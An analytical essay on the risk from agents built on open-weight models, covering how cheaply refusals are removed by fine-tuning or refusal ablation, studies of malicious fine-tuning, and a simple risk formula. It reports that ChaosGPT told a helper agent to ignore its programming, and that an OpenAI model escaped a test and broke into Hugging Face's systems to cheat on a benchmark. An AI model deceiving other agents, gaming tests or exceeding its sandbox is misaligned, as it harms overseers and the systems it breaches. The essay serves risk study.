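# Whether capability or hostile intent limits agents built from open-weight AI models

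## Open weights, safety training and AI agents

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls, and customers can use it only through an app, a website or an API (an interface for other programs). ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models. Developers train most models of both kinds to refuse requests for help with serious crimes. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing, connect it to tools and give it a destructive goal. People who study AI risk disagree about how much danger this adds. Some think open-weight models are too weak for their refusals to matter much, while others think the models are improving so fast that their present weakness is not very reassuring.

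Two of the leading open-weight models of late 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, come from China. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) identifies Z.ai as the international brand of the company Zhipu. The Paris company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in October, and Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which the newsletter The Rundown AI described as an American alternative to the Chinese models. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months in general ability and by four to seven months in cyber skills, according to measurements from 2026.

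### What a downloader holds

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers in that function, and they hold whatever the model has learned. Training adjusts them over trillions of words of text until the output becomes useful. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use to unrestricted releases of weights, training data and code. Open-weight models fall in between, because the developer releases the trained weights but usually keeps the data and training code. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) therefore reserves the term "open source" for releases that include all three.

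Someone who downloads a model's weights skips training, the most expensive step. Mistral trained Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). Using a downloaded model also takes little programming. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face includes a program of a few lines that loads the model and asks it a question.

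Anyone who holds the weights can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it: training it further on a comparatively small set of examples, which shifts the weights towards the behaviour in those examples. A hospital can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, but a criminal can also train the same model on compliant answers to criminal requests, then copy the altered version and pass it on. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that some closed services also sell fine-tuning, and that researchers have used it to get harmful behaviour out of closed models. But the developer of a closed model runs the training, so it can inspect the examples and close the account.

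Licences still formally bind anyone who downloads a model, but they hardly matter to someone planning an attack. According to Lambert, GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review for companies above a $10 billion threshold, and Kimi K3's requires a separate agreement from firms that sell access to the model and pass a $20 million threshold. Courts have tested few such terms.

### Which protections survive a download

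Developers can guard against misuse by controlling what a model learns, training it to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring its use. Downloading the model's weights affects each of these safeguards differently.

Deployment safeguards are protections outside the model, and only the party running the model can apply them. A typical one is a filter, a separate program that reads each request or answer and blocks the harmful ones. Others are identity checks, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and account bans. Anthropic, for instance, screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work and can shut accounts down, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. The weights themselves include none of these safeguards. A developer may publish a filter alongside its model, but Casper and colleagues call such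 tools trivial to disable, since the user can leave the filter switched off.

Many people who use open-weight models pay a company to run them, and that company can filter requests and ban customers just as the developer of a closed model can. People who run the weights on hardware they own or rent are free of these controls.

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer shows the model such requests and rewards refusals, which changes the weights. Because anyone who downloads the model gets those weights, a fresh copy will still turn down many plainly criminal requests. But the training mostly changes what the model tends to answer and leaves its knowledge in place, so fine-tuning in the opposite direction brings the answers back at little cost. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a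 defence can at most make the work laborious. They also point to thousands of text models already online that have been fine-tuned to switch the safeguards off, so an attacker may not need to do any fine-tuning.

If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, fine-tuning cannot recover it from the weights, so an attacker has to find the material and train the model on it. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from training data can be ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added afterwards. The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), likewise ranks data filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove.

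Filtering has had mixed results, however. In the research that Casper and colleagues review, one method needed less than 1% as much computing power as training the model, but it removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. Filters that removed whole scientific fields, such as the biology relevant to weapons, reduced models' knowledge of those fields. A filter that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, its own open-weight model, was ineffective. Filtering also does little to make models refuse harmful requests, since a readiness to help with them is a general disposition that doesn't come from any particular set of documents. Hacking may be the hardest case, because defending a computer system and attacking it require much of the same knowledge.

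Moonshot filtered material on cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the 57-point gain from the new training. The 81% score is for the model as released, before any outsider has retrained it on hacking material.

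Against a determined user, then, only missing knowledge can hold, and in the cyber domain the one large example shows a modest effect.

### Why a release is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this with the company's release of gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. If that model had shown a similar defect, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone install it, or changed or withdrawn the copies people already had. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this significantly hinders casual wrongdoers. Motivated ones can find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

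Developers' last chance to act is therefore just before release, and some have begun to extend that period. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying that the model had become better at finding security holes than planned and that it wanted to harden the model first. It released the weights on 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Mistral planned about three weeks of testing for Large 4 with developers, security specialists and government authorities. It also trained the model further during those weeks, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

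Two or three weeks are enough to catch an obvious defect, but they help less against whatever people work out later. A published model can become more useful to an attacker over time because people improve the software around it, even though its weights stay the same.

### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and outputs text. An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop to pursue a goal over many steps. Software called a harness connects the model to the tools and runs the loop. It sends the model a goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model for the next action. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the operator's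 budget runs out.

Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge interviewed by Hall (2026) in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, thinks much of the danger lies in the software surrounding the model. A chatbot can at worst give a malicious user useful advice, whereas an agent with access to files and the ability to run code can carry out the harmful act itself. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system, including the permissions an agent receives and the sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that confines it. This is useful advice for a company deploying an agent, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model sets the permissions and can do without the sandbox.

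An attacker needs a model, a harness, computing power and a goal. The model is free to download, and harnesses are often free too. The *Singapore Consensus* describes OpenClaw, a free agent program, and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. The operator supplies the goal in a few sentences of instruction, along with any hostile intent. The model needs no destructive goal of its own if it follows those instructions.

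Hardware limits who can run the largest open-weight models. Cornelißen gives 217 gigabytes of memory as the minimum for GLM-5.3, many times what an ordinary laptop has, and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are used in each calculation, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This design, called a "mixture of experts", saves computation but not memory, because any of the parameters may be needed for the next word. Even heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes. Some strong models need less. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studios, Apple's desktop machines for professionals, according to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*.

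Renting is cheaper to begin with. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $10 per million output tokens for the model. At those prices, an agent that reads ten million tokens and writes one million costs $30. Moonshot could monitor an attacker who used its service, so an attacker would more likely rent machines and load the weights there, which takes more money and some skill. But the rough scale of these costs suggests that computing power limits how many agents an attacker can run, and for how long, much more than whether the attacker can run one.

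### What openness is good for

Most people who download these models have ordinary reasons. Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that businesses adopt them for lower cost, data privacy and control. A firm that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its clients' records to anyone else. Mistral markets Large 4 on this kind of independence, which it calls sovereign AI. Groups that cannot afford to train a leading model can adapt one to a minority language or to legal drafting, and independent researchers can examine a model's internals to study its flaws. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Media Monitor*, thinks the clearest case for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

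Refusals that obstruct attackers can also obstruct defenders, who sometimes need a model that does not refuse. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they declined to analyse some of the malicious code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model, Hall reported.

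Companies involved in the public argument over open weights have a commercial interest in it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories published a letter defending open weights in July 2026. Nvidia sells the chips on which other people run open models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which did not sign, sell access to closed ones. These interests don't settle who is right. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they write that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous.

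Suppose someone downloads the best open-weight model, removes its refusals, connects it to a harness and tells it to do as much damage as it can. Does the model's limited ability keep the damage small, even though it is willing? Or can the model already do real harm once its refusals are removed, or will it be able to within a few months? If the answer changes as models improve, at what level of capability does it change?

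## The argument that capability is the limit

People who see little danger in open-weight agents usually accept that some users are hostile and that refusals come off easily. They doubt that the resulting agent can do much. Their argument goes like this:

1. Open-weight models trail the best closed models.
2. Agents fail at long tasks, and causing a catastrophe is a long task.
3. A weak agent adds little to what a hostile person can already do.
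4. Therefore, removing a model's refusals adds little danger.

A four-month lag behind the best closed model does not by itself make an open-weight model safe. The open-weight model is probably harmless if the closed model is, but if the closed model could help someone kill millions, an open-weight model might be able to do the same four months later. Failure at long tasks is better evidence of weakness, though a person can break a project into short tasks and correct the agent's mistakes between them. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that a weak agent adds little to what a hostile person can already do. That claim won't apply once agents are strong enough, so someone could accept the argument for the models of 2023 and reject it for those of 2027.

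### Who makes the argument

Lambert defended a version of this argument in April 2026, the week Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with unusually strong hacking skills. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he calls it "a total blessing" that open developers take 6 to 18 months to reproduce what a closed laboratory can do. He guesses that running such a model with 8 trillion parameters would take about 100 of Nvidia's H100 processors and cost roughly $10,000 a day, so far fewer people could run it than download it. He expects a release to give the best attackers better tools, but says it "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". He adds that people raised similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that those alarms passed.

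The lags measured in 2026 are at the short end of Lambert's range or below it. His cost estimate is for a model almost three times the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers. Lambert also concedes that hacking might be a red line, beyond which releasing a model's weights becomes "morally grey". And he says that image generators crossed their first red line long ago, because people use freely available ones to make fake sexual pictures of real people without consent. This is at least one exception to the record of false alarms, since the harm followed once the image models were good enough.

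The blogger Scott Alexander is neutral on open weights and expects that they will not last, but he opposes spending political effort on banning them now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written in August 2026, he argues that the harm will grow gradually enough for governments to react. He notes that most bioterrorists are very ineffective, with a median of zero deaths across the incidents on Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. Alexander imagines an AI-assisted anthrax campaign that kills two people instead of one, and expects governments to panic and ban everything at that point. This version of the argument assumes both that agents are weak and that a visible small disaster will come before a large one.

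OpenAI relied on a stricter version of this argument when it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first tried to make the model as dangerous as it could, a process testers call malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI trained the model with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats. It also trained the model to solve capture-the-flag hacking challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The resulting model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the "High" level of danger in the company's safety policy, and this finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

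This is a better test than asking whether the ordinary model refuses, because it assumes that an attacker will remove the refusals and then improve the model. But a sound version of the argument has to be narrow, because the result covers only one model, in two fields, with the training methods and harnesses that OpenAI had in August 2025.

Many of the people who worry most about hostile agents agree that early ones were weak. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) claims that a single person could cause a loss of control by unleashing a capable AI agent without safeguards, which is compatible with the view that a weak agent couldn't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the fact that released models can't be recalled becomes a bigger problem as models improve. The two camps therefore agree that harm requires capability, but they disagree about how much is needed and how soon open-weight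 models will have it.

### Three things called intent

Defence analysts often describe a threat as capability multiplied by intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the formula to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer on Cold War disarmament. Singer described how threatening a state looks to its rival as the product of the rival's estimates of that state's capability and intent. If either estimate is zero, so is the perceived threat. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat ended because the Soviet Union's fall removed the intent, not because anyone removed the weapons. Later writers added factors. Williams (2009), in *Terrorist Threat Analysis*, also multiplies by an adversary's authority to strike a particular target in a particular way.

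The formula suits missiles, which launch when someone gives the order. It needs more care with AI agents, because "intent" can refer to any of the following:

- the operator's aim, which is what the person running the agent wants to happen
- the goal written into the agent, which is the text of its instructions
- the model's readiness to comply, which is how likely it is to act on those instructions

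A person's aim in using an agent can differ from the goal they give it. A thief who asks an agent to look for flaws in a program, without saying whose program it is, has a hostile aim but has written an ordinary goal. A safety researcher may give an agent a murderous goal to see what happens, without wishing anyone harm. An agent can also do damage when neither the aim nor the goal is hostile. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to cheat on a benchmark and exploited a previously unknown software flaw to do so.

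Safety training affects how readily the model complies, not what its operator wants or asks for. It works best when a request is openly hostile, so a careful criminal can get help from a model that still has its refusals by hiding the purpose. Removing refusals lets through more of what hostile people attempt, but it does not make more people hostile.

### A simple model

A small formula shows how these factors combine:

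Expected successful attacks = N × w × s

N is the number of attempts by hostile people in a given period, w is the chance that the model complies, and s is the chance that a complying agent turns a failure into a success. The formula therefore counts only successful attacks that would have failed without the agent. "Expected" means the average over many such periods, so the number can be less than one.

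When someone removes the refusals, w becomes 1 and the expected number rises from N × w × s to N × s, an increase of N(1 − w)s.

Suppose hostile people make 1,000 attempts a year and the model complies with a tenth of them. These figures are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Chance that a complying agent makes the difference (s) | Successful attacks with refusals | Successful attacks without refusals | Added by removing refusals |
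|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Removing refusals adds one successful attack about every 111 years with the weakest agent and about every six weeks with the strongest. Both agents have the same safety training, and it is equally easy to remove.

In every row, removing the refusals makes successful attacks ten times as common. For the weakest agent, the increase is still negligible in absolute terms. The argument that capability is the limit is about the absolute increase, which is the right number to use when deciding how much to worry.

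The effects of compliance and capability multiply. Removing the weakest agent's refusals raises the expected number from 0.001 to 0.01. Improving the agent to the strongest level while keeping its refusals raises the number from 0.001 to 1, and making both changes raises it to 10. Most of the increase appears only when the two changes happen together, so it makes little sense to ask which one is to blame. Every improvement in capability also helps attackers ten times as much once the refusals are gone.

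If a model's developer never trained it to refuse anything, its w is already 1, so removing refusals adds no danger, however dangerous the model is. With s at 0.01, it would still lead to ten successful attacks a year. Evidence that refusals barely slow anyone down therefore supports the claim that removing refusals adds little danger, but not the claim that releasing the model adds little danger.

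### Where the model is too simple

The formula treats w as a fixed property of the model, but w also depends on what the attacker needs. If a model complies with one request in ten at random, someone who rephrases the same question 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer. An agent on a long job may need the model to comply at every step. Even if the model complies with nine steps in ten, the chance of getting through 20 steps without a refusal is only 12%. Real refusals are less random than this, and an operator can restart a stalled agent. Still, refusals may hinder long agentic projects more than they hinder people seeking a single answer, and removing them may matter more as agents take on longer work.

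Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose ten of the 1,000 attempts come from experts who would each have an even chance of succeeding with a complying agent, while the other 990 have no chance. The average s is then 0.005, and by the formula, removing refusals adds 4.5 successful attacks. But experts are also the most likely to get around refusals. If the model already complied with nine in ten of their attempts, removing refusals would add only 0.5. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, North Korea has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, so it probably needs a freely downloadable, compliant model less than a newcomer does. Refusals matter most for people who have the skill to use the help but couldn't get it some other way.

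Someone whose request one model refuses might instead jailbreak a closed model, hire a criminal or use an older model without refusals. If h is the chance that such a person finds equally good help elsewhere, removing refusals adds N(1 − w)s(1 − h) attacks. When h is one half, the nine extra attacks in the table fall to 4.5.

Companies that favour open weights rely heavily on this point. Nvidia accepts that people may weaken an open model's safeguards, but told Axios that such risks are "not unique to open systems". The July letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that closed models are not inherently safe either, since people can breach or misuse them. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies had signed the letter by 2 August, including OpenAI, which joined late. The point is fair, but it does not settle how large h is, because the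 developer of a closed model can still close an account halfway through an attack.

The choice of comparison can also mislead. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. If every developer compares its new model with the previous release, each gain in capability can look small even as the total grows.

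Finally, N may grow with s, because people are more likely to attempt an attack if they have seen one work. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper on technologies that could devastate civilisation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a first attack with an easy weapon to give other people the idea. If a tenfold rise in s brings a tenfold rise in N, successful attacks rise a hundredfold. In the table, raising s from 0.001 to 0.01 would then increase the effect of removing refusals from 0.9 successful attacks to 90, instead of to 9.

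Alexander finds some reassurance in the same mechanism. He thinks the strongest objection to his view is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that capability might climb from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it a thousandfold before anyone tries. He replies that attacks will become more frequent as they become deadlier, so the warning will come in time. If it doesn't come from bioterrorism, he thinks hacking will get people's attention. Whether more attempts lead to a warning or a disaster depends on the first successes, because a society can learn from a string of break-ins at companies but may not get the chance to learn from the release of a pathogen that spreads.

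### ChaosGPT, a willing and helpless agent

In April 2023 an anonymous programmer used Auto-GPT, a free harness, to create an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. The agent ran GPT-3.5, a closed model, through OpenAI's API, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. The case therefore doesn't test open-weight models, and OpenAI could have cut the agent off. But it shows what happened when someone gave a destructive goal to a weak model that mostly complied.

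The programmer described the agent as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and gave it four further goals: global dominance, chaos and destruction, control of humanity through manipulation, and immortality. The agent could browse the web, save files, run code and start other agents. It ran in "continuous mode", in which the loop continues until the agent reaches its goal.

ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. Its plan, which Futurism reproduced, was to write an article about the results and then work the weapons into its long-term strategy. It started a second agent, also running GPT-3.5, to do more research, but that agent replied that it supported peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive the second agent and told it to ignore its programming. The agent still declined, so ChaosGPT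 resumed searching Google itself. When Vice published *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

In a second video, the agent changed its plan. It wrote that destroying humanity might require "more power and resources, which I currently do not have", according to Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'*. It turned to manipulating people on Twitter, where it posted that the masses are easily swayed. According to Harrison Dupré in *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*, the account reached about 10,000 followers, most of whom had probably come to watch. The new plan also included a reminder to keep its methods legal.

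ChaosGPT appears to have been stopped by inability rather than refusal. The helper's refusal is the only one in these accounts, and it barely hindered the project because the main agent could run the same searches. The main agent accepted its goals from the start. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the project as having bypassed the model's safety filters, and attributes its harmlessness to an inability to make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. The agent's behaviour fits that explanation. Because its s was close to zero, removing all refusals would have made almost no difference.

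That is good evidence for the capability argument as it applied in 2023. It is weaker evidence about refusals, because the agent asked for web searches and tweets and never got far enough to need much that a model would decline. We don't know whether GPT-3.5 would have kept complying if the plan had required working malicious code. The operator's aim is also unclear. The operator posted the agent's thoughts on YouTube and may mainly have wanted viewers. A serious attacker would choose an achievable target and do the hardest parts by hand.

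One of the abilities ChaosGPT lacked was hacking computers. The best open-weight models can now do this, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on real software flaws show. It is a separate question whether they can plan and persist long enough to use that skill without a person guiding them.

### How many people want mass destruction

If hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, N is small, and few people might use even a capable agent without refusals to cause one. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He does not estimate their number, but he argues that people are so varied that some small fraction will choose almost any given act, however immoral or self-defeating, out of hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion or curiosity. The danger comes from people in the residual who also have the means. They have not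 obtained nuclear weapons because these require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people might then each destroy a city. He also considers weapons that take a semi-skilled team of five a year to build. Most cities would probably survive if each team produced one small, bulky nuclear bomb, but civilisation would probably fall within a few years if each team produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release. The number of willing people is the same in both cases, but with the pathogen it would be enough for one team to succeed.

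The philosopher Torres thinks fewer people want human extinction than is commonly assumed. In *Agential Risks* (2016), Torres imagines a world full of "doomsday buttons" and asks who would press one. A person who wants extinction must be willing to die and want everyone else dead too. That excludes most states and political movements, which want to rule or change the world and so need it to go on existing. In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), Torres gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity.

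Religious groups come closer, but Torres finds no notable one that combined suicide with a wish to kill everybody. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 12 people, expected its members to survive the coming war. The 39 members of Heaven's Gate who died in 1997 killed only themselves. Lone individuals worry Torres more because they are potentially the most numerous type. Torres thinks the two teenagers who carried out the Columbine school massacre would have pressed the button. This is a guess, but a plausible one, and someone like them would not need to recruit a group.

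Extinction is also a much more extreme aim than catastrophe. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) distinguishes it from three other aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, and setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber, wanted industrial society to collapse but did not want to end the species. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. So N is close to zero for organised groups seeking extinction, and larger for people who would accept millions of deaths.

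None of this yields a reliable number, but a calculation can show how small N would have to be. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses a similar two-part model to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once thousands or millions of people can end it. Suppose that one person in ten million would attempt mass killing in a given year if they had the means. Among eight billion people, that is 800 attempts, close to the 1,000 in the table. Now suppose the true figure is only ten. With w at 0.1 and s at 0.01, removing refusals adds 0.09 successful attacks a year. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one extra success is about 9% in a year and about 60% over ten years. A small number of willing people is therefore much less reassuring when s reaches one in a hundred and a single success could kill millions than when s is tiny.

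Some proposals are meant to reduce N directly. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in a reply to Bostrom, suggests shrinking the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation. That would help against every weapon, but it would do nothing about accidents, which the formula leaves out because it covers only hostile attempts. Torres calculates that if 500 people had access to a doomsday button, and each had a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, the chance of disaster in a decade would be 99%. The break-in at Hugging Face happened without anyone wanting it, though no agent today is as dangerous as a doomsday button.

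For ordinary crime, N is far larger. Alexander points out that hundreds of people get hacked every day, mostly by thieves who want money and have no wish to end the world. With that many attempts, even a small s produces a steady supply of successful attacks. The capability argument is therefore hardest to defend for hacking, where attackers are plentiful and the open-weight models are already good. It is easier to defend for mass killing, because few people try, but being wrong about s would be much more harmful there.

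## What removing safety training changes

In the formula N × w × s, removing a model's refusals raises w, the chance that the model complies with a hostile request. If the removal also damaged the model's abilities, it would lower s, the chance that a complying agent makes the difference. Researchers have found that compliance rises steeply and that, with the better methods, the model loses little or no ability.

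### The price of removal

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain (2026) cite this result and several like it in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. One team did the same to the 13-billion-parameter version. Another found that fine-tuning a model even on harmless examples can weaken its refusals, so a company that adapts a model for its customers may accidentally remove some of its protection. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models, which gives them a reason to stress how fragile refusals are, but people who favour open weights rarely dispute that refusals are fragile.

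The leading models of 2026 are much larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 40 times as many parameters as that Llama model, so if the cost rose in proportion, removing its safety training would cost about $8,000. The true figure is probably lower, because the model uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time and a cheaper method has appeared since 2023. This method, which researchers call refusal ablation and hobbyists call abliteration, changes the weights directly, without further training. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that removing refusals had recently become far easier and more popular.

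### Willing models and knowledgeable models

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how removing safety training affects models of different sizes. They tested five of Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They tested each model with its refusals intact, after fine-tuning, and after refusal ablation, but could not ablate the largest Llama.

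The team measured compliance by asking each model 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and having another AI model judge whether it answered or refused. They measured knowledge with nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects, recording the answer to which each model gave the highest probability so that refusals would not lower the score. They then multiplied the two scores. The product resembles w × s because it is high only when a model both complies and has the relevant knowledge.

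The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. After their safety training was removed, compliance rose to as much as 95%, while their knowledge barely changed. Accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, both before and after removal. The difference in the combined score before and after removal, which the team calls the "safety gap", grew with model size. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

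This widening follows almost directly from how the score works. Nearly all the original Llama models scored below 0.05 because they refused nearly everything. Once a model complies with almost every request, its combined score is close to its knowledge score, which rises with size. The experiment therefore shows that large models contain more knowledge and that safety training leaves it in place, not that refusals are easier to remove from large models.

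Raw accuracy also understates the difference between small and large models, because random guessing among four answers gives 25%. A model that knew about 40% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 55%, and one that knew about 80% would score 85%. By this estimate, removing safety training exposes twice as much knowledge in the largest Llama as in the smallest.

A developer who tests only the released version will miss this because, with refusals in place, the combined score was roughly the same at every size and the largest model looked about as safe as the smallest. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues could tell from public documents, Meta and Alibaba tested safety with refusals intact, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests.

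The team also checked whether removing safety training made the models worse at ordinary work. Each model answered 100 harmless trivia questions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku graded the answers. Fine-tuning typically lowered the grades by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. Refusal ablation, the cheaper method, made no material difference, so an attacker can get a compliant model without a significant loss of quality.

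The study is weaker evidence about catastrophic harm. A model that answers exam questions correctly may still be unable to guide someone through laboratory work or break into a network. The models may also do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones used in their place, which would make the combined score too high. All ten models had ordinary safety training, with none of the safeguards researchers have designed to survive fine-tuning.

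### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss distinguishes between an attacker removing the model's refusals and teaching it new skills. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could train gpt-oss a good deal further but couldn't train a similar model from scratch.

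The team first made a version of gpt-oss that refused nearly 0% of unsafe requests. This version could keep gpt-oss's score on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The team then tried to make it better at biology and hacking.

For biology, the researchers gave the model a web browser and trained it on existing biology questions, material from experts, and laboratory procedures with planted errors. They included the errors because, in early experiments, models trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in such procedures. They compared the trained model with a version of o3 that did not refuse and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

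| Biology test | What it measures | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
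| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |

The released gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused every question. The retrained version scored higher than human experts, who got about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, the skill a novice in a lab would most need help with.

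SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI's tests therefore show more clearly than SecureBio's that gpt-oss remained below o3.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, according to Wallace and colleagues. Specialised biology training seems to have added comparatively little. An attacker with far less money than OpenAI could therefore probably get much of the same improvement.

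In the hacking tests, by contrast, the released gpt-oss never refused, so removing its refusals made no difference. The team gave the model a command line with standard security tools and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, keeping the professional-level ones for the final test. Its score on those rose by less than the margin of error, and every version scored below o3.

The team also built five simulated networks that an attacker can break into only through a chain of steps. Every model they tried, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints. In most failures, the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early. These failures had little to do with hacking knowledge.

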